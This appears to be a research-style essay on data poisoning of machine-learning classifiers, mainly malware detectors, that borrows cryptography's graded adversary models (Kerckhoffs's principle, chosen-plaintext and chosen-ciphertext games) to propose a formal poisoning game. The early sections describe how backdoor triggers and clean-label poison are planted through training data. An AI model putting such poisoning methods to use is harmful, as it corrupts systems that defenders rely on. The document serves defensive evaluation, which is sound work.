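# Kerckhoffs's Principle and Graded Adversary Models for Evaluating Defenses Against Data Poisoning

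## Data poisoning and the parts of a threat model

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds, removes or alters a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, language models, and models for medical and financial records.

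Most of this work concerns supervised learning, in which a training algorithm receives inputs paired with their correct outputs (labels) and produces a model that predicts labels for new inputs. A malware detector is one example, which *SoK*, a survey of machine-learning security by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, also uses. The detector's builders turn each file into a list of numbers, called features, which might record the file's size or the system functions that the program calls. The model is a function $h_\theta(x)$ of those features $x$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training searches for values of $\theta$ that make a loss small, where the loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. If each file is represented as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, training places a surface in that space, called the decision boundary, and the model predicts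 "malicious" on one side and "benign" on the other. Finally, the builders measure accuracy on a test set that they kept out of training.

*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that malware detectors get worse as new malware appears, so their builders have to retrain them. Retraining takes tens to hundreds of millions of labeled files, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). Security companies therefore often take files from threat-intelligence platforms, to which any user can submit. The platform runs each file through a pool of antivirus engines, whose verdicts determine its label. The company may combine these files with a smaller set it has vetted itself. So an attacker may need only to upload a file to get it into the training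 data for the next version of the detector.

Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, the notes of an MIT lecture, give a compact definition of poisoning. An adversary receives a dataset of $n$ examples and returns one that differs from it in at most $\varepsilon n$ places. The fraction $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning budget. The attack succeeds if $\hat M$, the model trained on the altered data, is right significantly less often than $M$, the model trained on the clean data:

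$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\hat M(x)=f(x)] \;\ll\; \Pr_{x\sim D}[M(x)=f(x)]$$

Here $f$ gives the true label, and $x$ is a fresh example from the distribution $D$ that the clean data came from.

### What poisoners want

That inequality covers only one possible aim, a general loss of accuracy. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, calls this indiscriminate poisoning. NIST calls it "availability poisoning" because legitimate users lose the use of the model. In an early attack of this kind on spam filters, the attackers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and started to block legitimate messages. An attacker with this aim has to change the model a lot, since its predictions must go wrong on a good fraction of all inputs.

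Targeted poisoning aims at one input or a handful. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes an app developer who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. The developer cannot edit that app, so they can change the verdict only by changing the detector. An attacker may also want the reverse, for a particular piece of malware to pass as benign. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) notes that targeted attacks need less control over the training set than indiscriminate ones, and so are easier to carry out.

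A backdoor is hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger known to the attacker. If $F$ is a cleanly trained detector and $F_b$ is the backdoored one, the attacker wants $F_b(x)=F(x)$ for every ordinary file $x$, and $F_b(x')=\text{benign}$ for every malicious file $x'$ that carries the trigger. In the attack that Severi and colleagues describe, the trigger is a particular combination of feature values. The attacker puts it into harmless files, uploads them, waits for the company to retrain, and then puts the same combination into malware before releasing it. The attacker needs control over some of the training data and, later, over files that the finished detector will scan, but can reuse the trigger in any number of malicious files.

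### Poison with correct labels

The simplest way to poison a classifier is label flipping, or attaching wrong labels to training examples. Someone who uploads files to an antivirus platform cannot do this directly, because the engines assign the labels. That person is limited to clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker chooses the examples and the victim's own process labels them.

A correctly labeled example can still do harm. In the case of the rival app, the attacker collects real malware and alters it to resemble the app in as many features as possible, while keeping it malware. The engines correctly label these files malicious. Retraining then shifts the decision boundary to take in the new malicious points, and the app, which lies close to them, can end up on the malicious side. The backdoor attack also works with correct labels. Harmless files with the trigger are labeled "benign",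 and the detector learns to treat the trigger as evidence that a file is benign.

The term "clean-label" is slightly misleading, though, because the attacker's inability to write labels doesn't guarantee that the labels are true. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, consider an attacker who submits modified files to a labeling service and reads the verdicts to find files that antivirus engines mislabel. The resulting labels are false even though they came from the victim's normal process.

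### Surrogate models and transferability

To choose good poison, an attacker has to predict what training will do with it. Cinà and colleagues write the problem in two levels:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(V,\theta^{*}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^{*}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}(D\cup D_p^{\delta},\,\theta)$$

Here $D$ is the clean training data (a set, though above it was a distribution), $D_p^{\delta}$ is the poison, and $\delta$ represents the changes the attacker makes to the poison. The right-hand part is the victim's training run, which produces parameters $\theta^{*}$ from the clean data and the poison together. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the $\delta$ that maximizes the trained model's loss on a set of examples $V$. For an indiscriminate attack, $V$ is a sample of ordinary inputs. Poison is harder to compute than a change to a single file at scanning time because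 each adjustment to $\delta$ also changes the solution of the training problem.

An attacker who does not have $D$, or does not know the training algorithm, cannot work out $\theta^{*}$. The attacker usually trains a surrogate model on similar data, ideally from the same distribution, designs the poison against it, and submits the poison in the hope that it will also work on the real model. Transferability is the degree to which it does. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) analyzes this mathematically under the simplifying assumption that the loss is roughly linear near the attack point. In this analysis, success depends partly on how sensitive the victim's model is to small changes in its input, and partly on how similar the most damaging changes are for the surrogate and the victim. A company therefore gains less than it might expect from keeping its model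 secret, because the attacker only needs a model that fails in similar ways.

### Families of defense

Cinà and colleagues sort more than 70 defenses into six families. The most direct approach is to filter the data before training. A filter may discard examples that lie far from the rest, or cluster the data and drop suspicious groups. One early method tests each example separately and excludes it if adding it lowers accuracy. Such filters rely on poisoned examples looking or acting differently from ordinary data, a difference that a careful attacker will try to prevent.

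Robust training changes the training procedure, not the data, so that a small number of examples cannot have much influence. For example, the defender can train several models and combine their predictions by voting.

Other defenses start from the finished model. Model inspection tries to decide whether a model contains a backdoor, and trigger reconstruction searches for the pattern that would activate it. If the defender finds a backdoor, model sanitization tries to remove it. The last of the six families filters inputs to the deployed model in case they carry a trigger. Searching for triggers does not help against a targeted attack on a single app, because that attack has no trigger. The choice of defense also depends on what the defender has access to. Filtering the training data requires access to that data, robust training requires control of the training run, and some methods require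 a set of examples that the defender knows to be clean.

### Goal, knowledge and control

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and control under which a defense is claimed to work. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defense itself. They argue that without a threat model, a proposed defense is often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". They write about attackers who alter a model's inputs rather than its training data, but their argument applies equally to poisoning. Suppose a company claims that its filter stops poisoning. If the attacker may rewrite the whole training set, the claim is plainly false. If the company can answer every successful attack by saying it had a different attacker in mind, no experiment could contradict the claim.

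Authors divide threat models into slightly different parts. Many say "capabilities" instead of "control", and the MIT notes list only capabilities and goal. Knowledge is worth keeping separate because a company uses different means to limit what an attacker can find out and what an attacker can change.

Suppose a company defends its malware detector with two checks. Before each retraining, it removes submitted files whose features look unusual. After retraining, it releases the new detector only if accuracy on a vetted test set has not dropped. These checks are a sensible defense against an attacker who wants to ruin the detector, because the damage would lower accuracy and the company could keep the old version. The second check is less effective against attackers with other goals. An attacker who wants the detector to block one rival app can leave accuracy almost unchanged, and the app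 is probably not in the test set. A backdoor would also pass the second check, because the vetted files do not contain the trigger.

Attackers with the same goal, a backdoor, can differ in what they know. Each has to decide which values to write into the features that make up the trigger. An attacker who knows the company's benign files well can pick values that are common and tend to occur together. One who doesn't may produce a combination that hardly any real file has. Utomo and colleagues compare several ways of choosing these values and find that a filter that removes poison with rare values misses most of the poison with some of the more ordinary-looking ones. Blending in usually weakens the backdoor, though, because rare values tend to give a stronger one.

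The attacker's control over training matters just as much. Papernot and colleagues rank access to training from weak to strong: reading the data, injecting new examples, modifying existing ones, and corrupting the learning algorithm. An attacker who can only upload files has to get them past the company's filter, while one who can edit the stored training set after filtering bypasses it. Control also varies among attackers who can only upload files. For example, malware must still work after the attacker has altered it, which limits the features the attacker can change. A tool that looks for wrong labels may help against an attacker who can flip them, but there are no wrong labels to find if the poisoned examples are labeled correctly.

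### Why "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse

Much of the literature reduces all of this to two terms. A white-box attacker knows the system, a black-box attacker does not, and "gray-box" covers anything in between. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) notes that research often treats an attacker's knowledge and capabilities as either present or absent.

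Suciu and colleagues describe a commercial malware detector that fits neither term. An attacker can copy its architecture, which is public, but has to guess at its training data, which is private because the company collected it from customers' machines. The attacker can compute the known features, such as the system calls a program makes, but not the undisclosed ones, such as a score for the file's reputation. "Gray-box" describes this attacker correctly but is too vague to be much use to a tester. Suciu and colleagues add that security companies often keep features secret rather than algorithms, so a test that hides only the algorithm from the attacker misses the secret the company relies on.

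The terms "white-box" and "black-box" also have no fixed definitions. NIST reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, while Papernot and colleagues use it for an attacker who has some information about the model or its original training data. An attacker who has obtained only a tenth of the detector's training files is therefore gray-box under NIST's definition and white-box under Papernot's. The black-box attacker of Demontis and colleagues knows the complete set of features, while that of Yang and colleagues knows nothing about the features, the data or the model. Reports that a defense holds against black-box poisoning can therefore refer to attackers of very different strength.

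Some papers describe attackers in finer detail. Severi and colleagues test five attackers and list separately each one's knowledge of the features, architecture, parameters and training data, and its control over features and labels. Suciu and colleagues propose a general scheme, the FAIL model, with four dimensions (Features, Algorithm, Instances and Leverage).

Cryptography has defined its adversaries precisely for decades. A National Academies publication records the remark that the field made no progress until it formally specified how adversaries and defenders interact, and that machine learning may have the same opportunity. The 2018 paper on the FAIL model proposed that machine learning adopt similarly precise adversary definitions. It is not obvious that cryptography's explicit, ranked attacker assumptions can be used for data poisoning, because a cipher's designer chooses everything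 that goes into the cipher, while some of the data used to build a detector comes from the attacker.

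## How cryptography specifies what an attacker knows and can do

A cipher turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext, which anyone with the right key can turn back. According to *Formal Models for Cryptography*, a course handout from the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, any definition of an attacker must specify what access the attacker has to the system, how much computing power the attacker has, and what would count as breaking the system. The handout takes for granted what the attacker knows, since cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows everything about the system except the key.

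### Kerckhoffs's principle

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs gave six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders can use with each other indefinitely, as opposed to one that a few people use for a short exchange of letters. The system must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Users must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it when they like. The system must also work over the telegraph, be portable and operable by one person, and be easy to use.

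People now call the requirement about enemy hands Kerckhoffs's principle. By "secrecy" Kerckhoffs meant the secrecy of the tables, code dictionaries and machines, not of the key. He argued that if many people hold a secret device, the enemy may capture it in any engagement that one of them takes part in, even if all the clerks are loyal. He gave an example from Napoleon's war in Spain, when a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French marshal Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns.

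Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) states the same assumption mathematically. It defines a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations $T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_m$, one for each key, and each key has a probability of being chosen. The enemy knows the whole family and all the probabilities, but not which transformation the sender picked. A system with only one key therefore has no secrecy, because the enemy can apply the inverse transformation. Later writers shortened the assumption to "the enemy knows the system" and named it Shannon's maxim.

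Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know which system they face, and he gave two answers. The first was that doubt about the system can count as part of the key. If the enemy thinks a message could come from any of three equally likely types of cipher, the sender's choice of type adds $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits, to the key. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, already has a key of about 88 bits, since there are $26!$ ways to do it. Hiding the design therefore adds very little, even while the enemy doesn't know it. Shannon's second answer was that assuming the enemy knows the system is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because the enemy will find it out eventually.

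Keys leak too, but an army can agree on a new key much more easily than it can design, build and distribute a new machine. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, generalizes this to any security system, arguing that every secret is a possible point of failure, so secrets should be few and easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people who cite the principle often forget Kerckhoffs's requirement that users be able to change the key. Kerckhoffs thought this ability was essential but warned commanders not to rely on it during a long campaign, when they might be unable to change keys on time.

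A public design also gets more scrutiny. Kerckhoffs wanted the army to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighboring countries could copy freely. He thought officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the mistakes that reveal keys.

HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures (which show who wrote a message and that nobody has altered it), recently received this scrutiny when its designers entered it in a public competition run by NIST. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review when the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover the key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$. Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it.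 The episode supports open design, but it also shows that publication gives people a chance to find flaws and doesn't guarantee that they will. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, a post on cryptographer Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, notes that the attack used well-known tools, so human reviewers could have found it earlier.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a designer may not rely on the design staying secret. The principle doesn't require designers to publish or imply that secrecy is useless, though people sometimes read it that way. A government can keep a cipher classified and still follow the principle, provided that the cipher would remain secure if the design leaked. A public design can also be weak, and Kerckhoffs spent much of his article breaking well-known ciphers.

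### The ladder of access

Kerckhoffs's principle specifies what the attacker knows about the design, but not what the attacker can get from the running system. Cryptographers use a ranked series of attacks to specify that.

| Attack | What the attacker can obtain |
|---|---|
| Ciphertext-only | Ciphertexts |
| Known-plaintext | Also some plaintexts with their ciphertexts |
| Chosen-plaintext | Also encryptions of messages the attacker chooses |
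| Chosen-ciphertext, before the challenge | Also decryptions of chosen ciphertexts, until the attacker receives the ciphertext to be broken (the challenge) |
| Chosen-ciphertext, after the challenge | Also decryptions afterwards, of anything except the challenge itself |

Kerckhoffs demonstrated a ciphertext-only attack on simple substitution. E is the most common letter in French, so the most common character in the ciphertext probably stands for E, and the codebreaker can then work out the rest. In the Second World War, British codebreakers attacked the German Enigma machine using known plaintexts, which they called "cribs". American codebreakers carried out something close to a chosen-plaintext attack in 1942. They suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, so they had the base there report by unencrypted radio that it was short of fresh water. A Japanese message soon reported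 that AF was short of water.

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt. Designers therefore have to assume at least a chosen-plaintext attack, since every attacker can encrypt whatever they like. Chosen-ciphertext access sounds much less plausible because it seems to require the secret key's owner to decrypt messages for the attacker. Cryptographers call the version in which this access ends before the challenge a "lunchtime attack", after an employee who leaves a decryption device unattended while at lunch.

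Cryptographers use oracles to write this access into a definition. An oracle answers the attacker's queries without showing how it computes the answers. UNCG writes $A^{\mathcal E}$ for an attack algorithm $A$ that can call an encryption oracle $\mathcal E$, and $A^{\mathcal E,\mathcal D}$ for one that can also call a decryption oracle $\mathcal D$. The oracles use the secret key, but the attacker never sees it.

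### The indistinguishability game

The definition of a broken cipher has to include leaks of partial information, not only attacks that recover the whole message. UNCG gives the example of an attacker who can learn only whether the plaintext, read as a number, is odd or even. If a general sends either "attack" or "retreat", and "attack" is odd while "retreat" is even, the attacker learns the battle plan. Cryptographers therefore ask for a cipher that reveals nothing about the plaintext except its length. Goldwasser and Micali formalized this requirement in the early 1980s as semantic security.

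Their definition is hard to work with directly, but there is an equivalent one in the form of a game. If an attacker can learn any property of a plaintext from its ciphertext, then the attacker can pick two messages, one with the property and one without, and tell their encryptions apart. The chosen-plaintext version of the game goes as follows:

1. A challenger, who stands for the honest user, generates a key and keeps it secret.
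2. The adversary calls the encryption oracle as often as it likes and then submits two messages of equal length, $p_0$ and $p_1$.
3. The challenger flips a coin to get a bit $b$, encrypts $p_b$, and hands over the result $c$, the challenge.
4. The adversary may call the encryption oracle again, and then outputs a guess $b'$. It wins if $b'=b$.

An adversary that ignores $c$ and guesses at random wins half the time. What matters is therefore how far its chance of winning is from one half, which cryptographers call its advantage:

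$$\mathrm{Adv}_{A}(\lambda)=\left|\Pr[A \text{ wins}]-\tfrac12\right|$$

The formula takes an absolute value because reversing the guesses of an adversary that usually loses gives one that usually wins. The result is at most $\tfrac12$ here, but some authors double it so that it runs from 0 to 1.

The symbol $\lambda$ is the security parameter, for example the length of the key in bits. An efficient adversary is an algorithm, possibly randomized, whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $\lambda$. Without such a limit, very few ciphers would be secure. Shannon proved that perfectly hiding a message from an adversary with unlimited time requires at least as many keys as possible messages, which is impractical for most purposes. The limit on computation corresponds to Kerckhoffs's demand for a cipher that is indecipherable in practice.

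Nor can the definition demand an advantage of exactly zero. Consider an adversary that picks a key at random and tests it against a few encryptions from the oracle. With probability $2^{-\lambda}$ the key is right and the adversary wins for certain. Otherwise it flips a coin. Its chance of winning is

$$2^{-\lambda}+\left(1-2^{-\lambda}\right)\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12+2^{-(\lambda+1)}$$

For a 128-bit key, that is an advantage of $2^{-129}$. The definition therefore requires every efficient adversary's advantage to be negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below $1/\lambda^k$ for every fixed $k$ as $\lambda$ grows.

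Cryptographers define security against chosen-ciphertext attacks by adding a decryption oracle to the game, either in step 2 only or in steps 2 and 4. In step 4 the oracle does not decrypt $c$ itself, since otherwise the adversary would win every time.

### Two schemes that fail

Deterministic encryption always gives the same ciphertext for the same message and key. If someone answers a question by encrypting either "Yes" or "No" this way, an attacker with an encryption oracle can learn the answer by asking for the encryption of "Yes" and comparing it with the ciphertext. In the game, the adversary submits any two different messages, asks for the encryption of $p_0$, and checks whether it equals $c$. It wins every time, with advantage $\tfrac12$, after one query.

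This attack doesn't depend on any weakness in the cipher, so it works even against AES, the standard that protects most internet traffic, when AES encrypts single blocks directly. A scheme can resist chosen-plaintext attacks only if encrypting the same message twice gives different results, so practical schemes mix in a random or never-repeated value each time.

ElGamal, a public-key scheme from the 1980s, does this. It uses a group, here a set of numbers that the users multiply modulo a prime, with a generator $g$ whose powers produce the whole set. The secret key is a random exponent $a$, and the public key is $h=g^a$. To encrypt $m$, the sender picks a fresh random exponent $r$ and sends

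$$(c_1,c_2)=(g^r,\; m\cdot h^r)$$

The receiver computes $c_1^{\,a}=g^{ra}=h^r$ and divides $c_2$ by it to get $m$.

The proof that ElGamal resists chosen-plaintext attacks rests on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption that no efficient algorithm given $g^a$ and $g^r$ can tell $g^{ar}$ from a random element of the group. If $h^r$ really were random, $m\cdot h^r$ would be random too, whatever $m$ was, and every adversary's advantage would be zero. So any efficient adversary with a noticeable advantage against the real scheme, whatever its method, could be used to tell $h^r$ from a random element, which the assumption rules out.

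With a decryption oracle, ElGamal fails at once. Anyone can turn an encryption of $m$ into an encryption of $2m$ by doubling the second part:

$$(c_1,\,2c_2)=(g^r,\;2m\cdot h^r)$$

For example, take multiplication modulo 23, with $g=2$ and secret key $a=6$, so that $h=2^6=18$. To encrypt $m=3$ with $r=3$, the sender computes $g^r=8$ and $h^r=13$ and sends $(8,\,16)$, since $3\times 13=39=16$ modulo 23. The attacker changes this to $(8,\,9)$. The receiver also computes $h^r=13$ and decrypts the altered ciphertext to 6, because $6\times 13=78=9$ modulo 23.

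In the game, the adversary receives the challenge ciphertext, doubles its second part and submits the result to the decryption oracle. The oracle must decrypt it because it differs from the challenge. The adversary halves the answer, sees which of its two messages was encrypted, and wins every time. This attack requires access to the oracle after the challenge, because the adversary has to modify the challenge ciphertext.

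### How the attacks relate to each other

Cryptographers call an encryption scheme malleable if an attacker can change a ciphertext so that the hidden message changes in a meaningful way, as with ElGamal. Dolev, Dwork and Naor introduced the opposite property, non-malleability, in 1991. The field then had two goals for public-key encryption, indistinguishability and non-malleability, and three kinds of attacker access: chosen plaintext, and chosen ciphertext before or after the challenge.

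Bellare, Desai, Pointcheval and Rogaway (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, worked out how the six combinations relate. They proved that, for any kind of access, a non-malleable scheme also has indistinguishable encryptions. The two goals are equivalent when the attacker can use the decryption oracle after the challenge, so a designer can then prove security in the simpler indistinguishability game and get non-malleability as well.

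The paper also proves separations, which show that one property does not imply another. Each proof starts with a scheme that has the first property and alters it so that it keeps that property but lacks the second. For example, suppose a scheme's encryptions are indistinguishable to an attacker who has decryptions before the challenge. The altered scheme encrypts a string of bits $x$ as a pair, an encryption of $x$ and an encryption of $\bar x$, which is $x$ with every bit flipped. The receiver decrypts only the first half. The pair still reveals nothing about $x$ to this attacker. But anyone can swap the two halves to get a valid encryption of $\bar x$, so the altered scheme is malleable even under a chosen-plaintext attack. It also fails if the attacker can use the decryption oracle after the challenge, since the attacker can submit the swapped pair and flip the bits of the answer to recover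 $x$.

An even simpler alteration separates chosen-plaintext security from chosen-ciphertext security when the goal is indistinguishability. The altered decryption procedure outputs the secret key when given one special input. This doesn't help an attacker without a decryption oracle, but an attacker with one can get the key in a single query. Although the scheme is contrived, it shows that a proof of security against chosen plaintexts cannot by itself guarantee security against chosen ciphertexts.

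In the same year, Bleichenbacher showed that chosen-ciphertext access was realistic by attacking RSA encryption as used in SSL, the protocol that then protected web traffic. The sender's software padded the message into a block $m$ that began with the bytes 0 and 2, then used the public key $(n,e)$ to encrypt it as $c=m^e \bmod n$. Some servers returned a recognizable error if a decrypted block did not begin with those bytes. The servers never returned decrypted messages, so the attacker learned one bit per query, which was whether the format was right.

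The server's responses about the format were enough to recover a message $m$ from its recorded ciphertext $c$. The attacker picks a number $s$ and sends $c\cdot s^e \bmod n$, which decrypts to $m\cdot s \bmod n$. This is the same kind of multiplication that breaks ElGamal. If the server accepts the format, $m\cdot s \bmod n$ must lie in a narrow range, which rules out most values of $m$. Repeating this with other values of $s$ leaves a single value. Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack takes about a million queries, few enough to send to a real server. Until then, engineers could regard the decryption oracle as purely theoretical. The next version of the RSA standard added a padding method designed to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks.

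### Forging signatures

These definitions are mostly about confidentiality, but keeping a message secret doesn't stop an attacker from altering it. UNCG gives the example of the one-time pad, which hides messages perfectly. An attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted message, even without being able to read the message. Protection against such changes is called integrity, and poisoning attacks the integrity of a model's training data.

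Digital signatures protect integrity. The signer uses a secret key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone can check it with the public key. *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) defined the standard game. The adversary gets the public key and an oracle that signs any message it submits, and it can choose each message after seeing the earlier signatures. It wins if it produces a valid signature on a message it did not submit. Guessing almost never produces a valid signature, so the baseline is close to zero and the advantage is the probability of winning.

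The paper also ranks what a forger might achieve, from most to least serious: recovering the secret key, signing any message, signing one particular message chosen in advance, and signing a single message of no particular use. The standard definition counts even the last as a break, and it lets the attacker obtain any number of other signatures. It is the hardest definition for a scheme to meet because it combines the least ambitious goal with the broadest access.

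The simplest RSA signatures do not meet this standard. The signature on $m$ is $m^d \bmod n$, where $d$ is secret, so multiplying the signatures on $m_1$ and $m_2$ gives a valid signature on $m_1 m_2$. An attacker who wants a signature on a contract that the signer would refuse can, in principle, factor the number that represents the contract and ask for signatures on the harmless-looking factors. Practical schemes prevent this by scrambling the message with a hash function before signing.

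### How cryptanalysts report an attack

AES has no security proof comparable to ElGamal's. Cryptographers trust it because decades of attempts to break it have failed. When cryptanalysts make even partial progress, they report it along with the access an attacker would need. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Since nobody can do much against all ten, researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin is left.

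*Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini, July 2026) describes a faster attack on seven-round AES, found by Claude Mythos Preview. In the chosen-plaintext model it uses, the attacker obtains encryptions of $2^{105}$ chosen plaintexts under a single unknown key, then does work equal to between $2^{89.3}$ and $2^{91.4}$ encryptions. The best earlier attack, from 2013, needed the same number of chosen plaintexts and work equal to $2^{99}$ encryptions. Trying every key would take up to $2^{128}$ encryptions.

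Both attacks guess some bytes of the key, use them to undo the outermost rounds, and look up the result in a huge precomputed table. The new attack computes a fingerprint of the data that does not depend on one of those bytes, so the attacker no longer has to try all 256 possibilities for it. Computing the fingerprint takes extra work, and the new attack is roughly 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor, depending on how that work is counted.

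Despite this speedup, the main attack needs $2^{105}$ chosen plaintexts, which a device encrypting a billion blocks a second would take more than a quadrillion years to produce. Nasr and Carlini state that data is still the bottleneck, and that the main attack is no better than the old one when judged by its largest single requirement. They therefore give a second version that balances the requirements. It needs about $2^{96}$ each of chosen plaintexts, work and memory, compared with $2^{97}$, $2^{99}$ and $2^{98}$ before, and succeeds about 63 percent of the time. *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), submitted a day after Anthropic's announcement, also reduced the time and memory needed for the 2013 attack, using a related property of AES.

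A headline saying that AI had made an attack on AES hundreds of times faster would be true but needlessly alarming. The full report gives the number of rounds attacked, the type of access, the amount of data, time and memory required, and the chance of success. These figures let a reader see that the attack threatens nobody's data and compare it exactly with the 2013 attack.

### What makes the ladder useful

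These definitions specify the attacker's goal and access separately, so either can change without affecting the other. This let Bellare and colleagues combine two goals with three kinds of access. It also makes clear which part of a claim has to change when a scheme fails. ElGamal's designer can keep the goal of hiding every property of the message and drop only the claim that the scheme achieves it against attackers who can obtain decryptions.

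For a fixed goal, more access never hurts the best attacker. An adversary with a decryption oracle can ignore it and do whatever it would have done without one. A proof of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks therefore also covers attacks with chosen plaintexts, known plaintexts or ciphertexts alone. Likewise, an attack that succeeds with limited access still works when the attacker has more. This is why cryptographers concentrate on powerful attackers, even though most real ones only intercept ciphertexts. However, one failed chosen-ciphertext attack reveals little about whether a scheme resists chosen-plaintext attacks, because the ranking applies to the best attacker at each level and not to particular attacks.

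Finally, the claim covers every efficient attacker, including those who use methods that nobody has thought of yet. This is much stronger than claiming that a scheme has withstood all published attacks, and cryptographers can rarely prove it outright. For ElGamal they prove it from an assumption about one mathematical problem, and for AES they rely on the record of attempts to break it. The claim also covers only the access that the definition allows, so a proof of security against chosen-plaintext attacks did not protect messages when a server leaked one bit about each decryption. One efficient adversary that gains a noticeable advantage within the stated access is enough to refute the claim.

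## Recasting data poisoning as a security game

Machine-learning researchers have rarely made claims about every attacker of a given kind. In a 2018 position paper, the computer scientist Tudor Dumitraş and three colleagues complained that researchers judged new defenses against samples from one attack algorithm rather than against a general class of adversaries. Attack research had a related problem. Without common definitions, the designers of an attack could assume an attacker with whatever abilities the attack needed, even abilities no real attacker would have.

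Suppose a test shows that a filter removes 95 percent of the poison that a published algorithm generates. Someone who has read about the filter can switch to another algorithm. The test therefore gives only a lower bound on the damage that an attacker with the same knowledge and control could do, but a company that deploys the filter needs an upper bound.

The group proposed the FAIL model as a remedy. In the full version by Suciu and colleagues, a FAIL description lists the features the attacker can read, the learning algorithm it uses to design the poison, the labeled examples it has, and the features it can change. This describes the attacker well. A cryptographer would also want to know the order of events and the attacker's probability of winning, which a security game provides.

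### What earlier researchers took from cryptography

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues had made this complaint before 2018. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), they warned that measuring a learner's performance under one type of attack would lead to an arms race, as adversaries came up with attacks that the evaluation had left out. They also assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and called this assumption standard security practice.

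*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) cites Kerckhoffs's principle by name and assumes that the poisoner knows the exact trained model throughout the attack. This goes further than the principle requires, because a trained model depends on data that the attacker may never have seen. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues explicitly compared learning algorithms with ciphers. They thought designers should assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, just as cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the encryption algorithm. But they also warned that an attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can reconstruct the model exactly, and that this assumption may be too pessimistic.

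An early paper, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), also describes attacks on learning systems as a game. The defender first chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker then chooses one procedure for influencing the training data and another for influencing the inputs that the finished model will receive. The model is then trained and evaluated, and the outcome is the total loss from its mistakes.

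This game specifies players and moves, but it lacks some of what makes a cryptographic definition useful. A high cost could mean a strong attack or a poor learner, because the game does not compare it with the cost after training on clean data. The game also leaves the attacker's information and share of the data to be specified for each application. Early researchers therefore had Kerckhoffs's assumption and the outline of a game, but no equivalent of cryptographic advantage.

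### A poisoning game

Most of the missing parts are easy to add. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, lists the standard components of a security game as a setup phase, the adversary's queries and a winning condition. A game for poisoning can have the same components:

1. The defender publishes the learning algorithm $L$, including any filter or other defense.
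2. The challenger draws a clean sample $S$ of $n$ labeled examples from a distribution $D$.
3. The challenger gives the adversary the information that its grade allows. This may be a description of $D$, part of $S$, or all of $S$.
4. The adversary changes at most $\varepsilon n$ examples, which produces a corrupted dataset $S'$. If the adversary has not seen $S$, it sends its changes to the challenger, who makes them.
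5. The challenger makes the learner's random choices $r$ and trains a model $h=L(S';r)$.
6. The adversary wins if $h$ satisfies a winning condition $W$.

For clean-label poisoning, the challenger also labels the adversary's examples in step 4, using the victim's normal process.

The winning condition depends on the attacker's goal. For the rival app $t$, it could be $h(t)=\text{malicious}$. The game has to fix $t$ before step 2, since otherwise the adversary could pick an app that the detector would misclassify even without poisoning. Suciu and colleagues also give their attacker the goal of leaving overall performance almost unchanged, which they measure by dividing the poisoned model's performance by the clean model's. A game can include that goal by requiring the ratio to stay above, say, 0.99. For a backdoor, the challenger could draw a malicious file at random, add the trigger, and check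 whether $h$ classifies it as benign.

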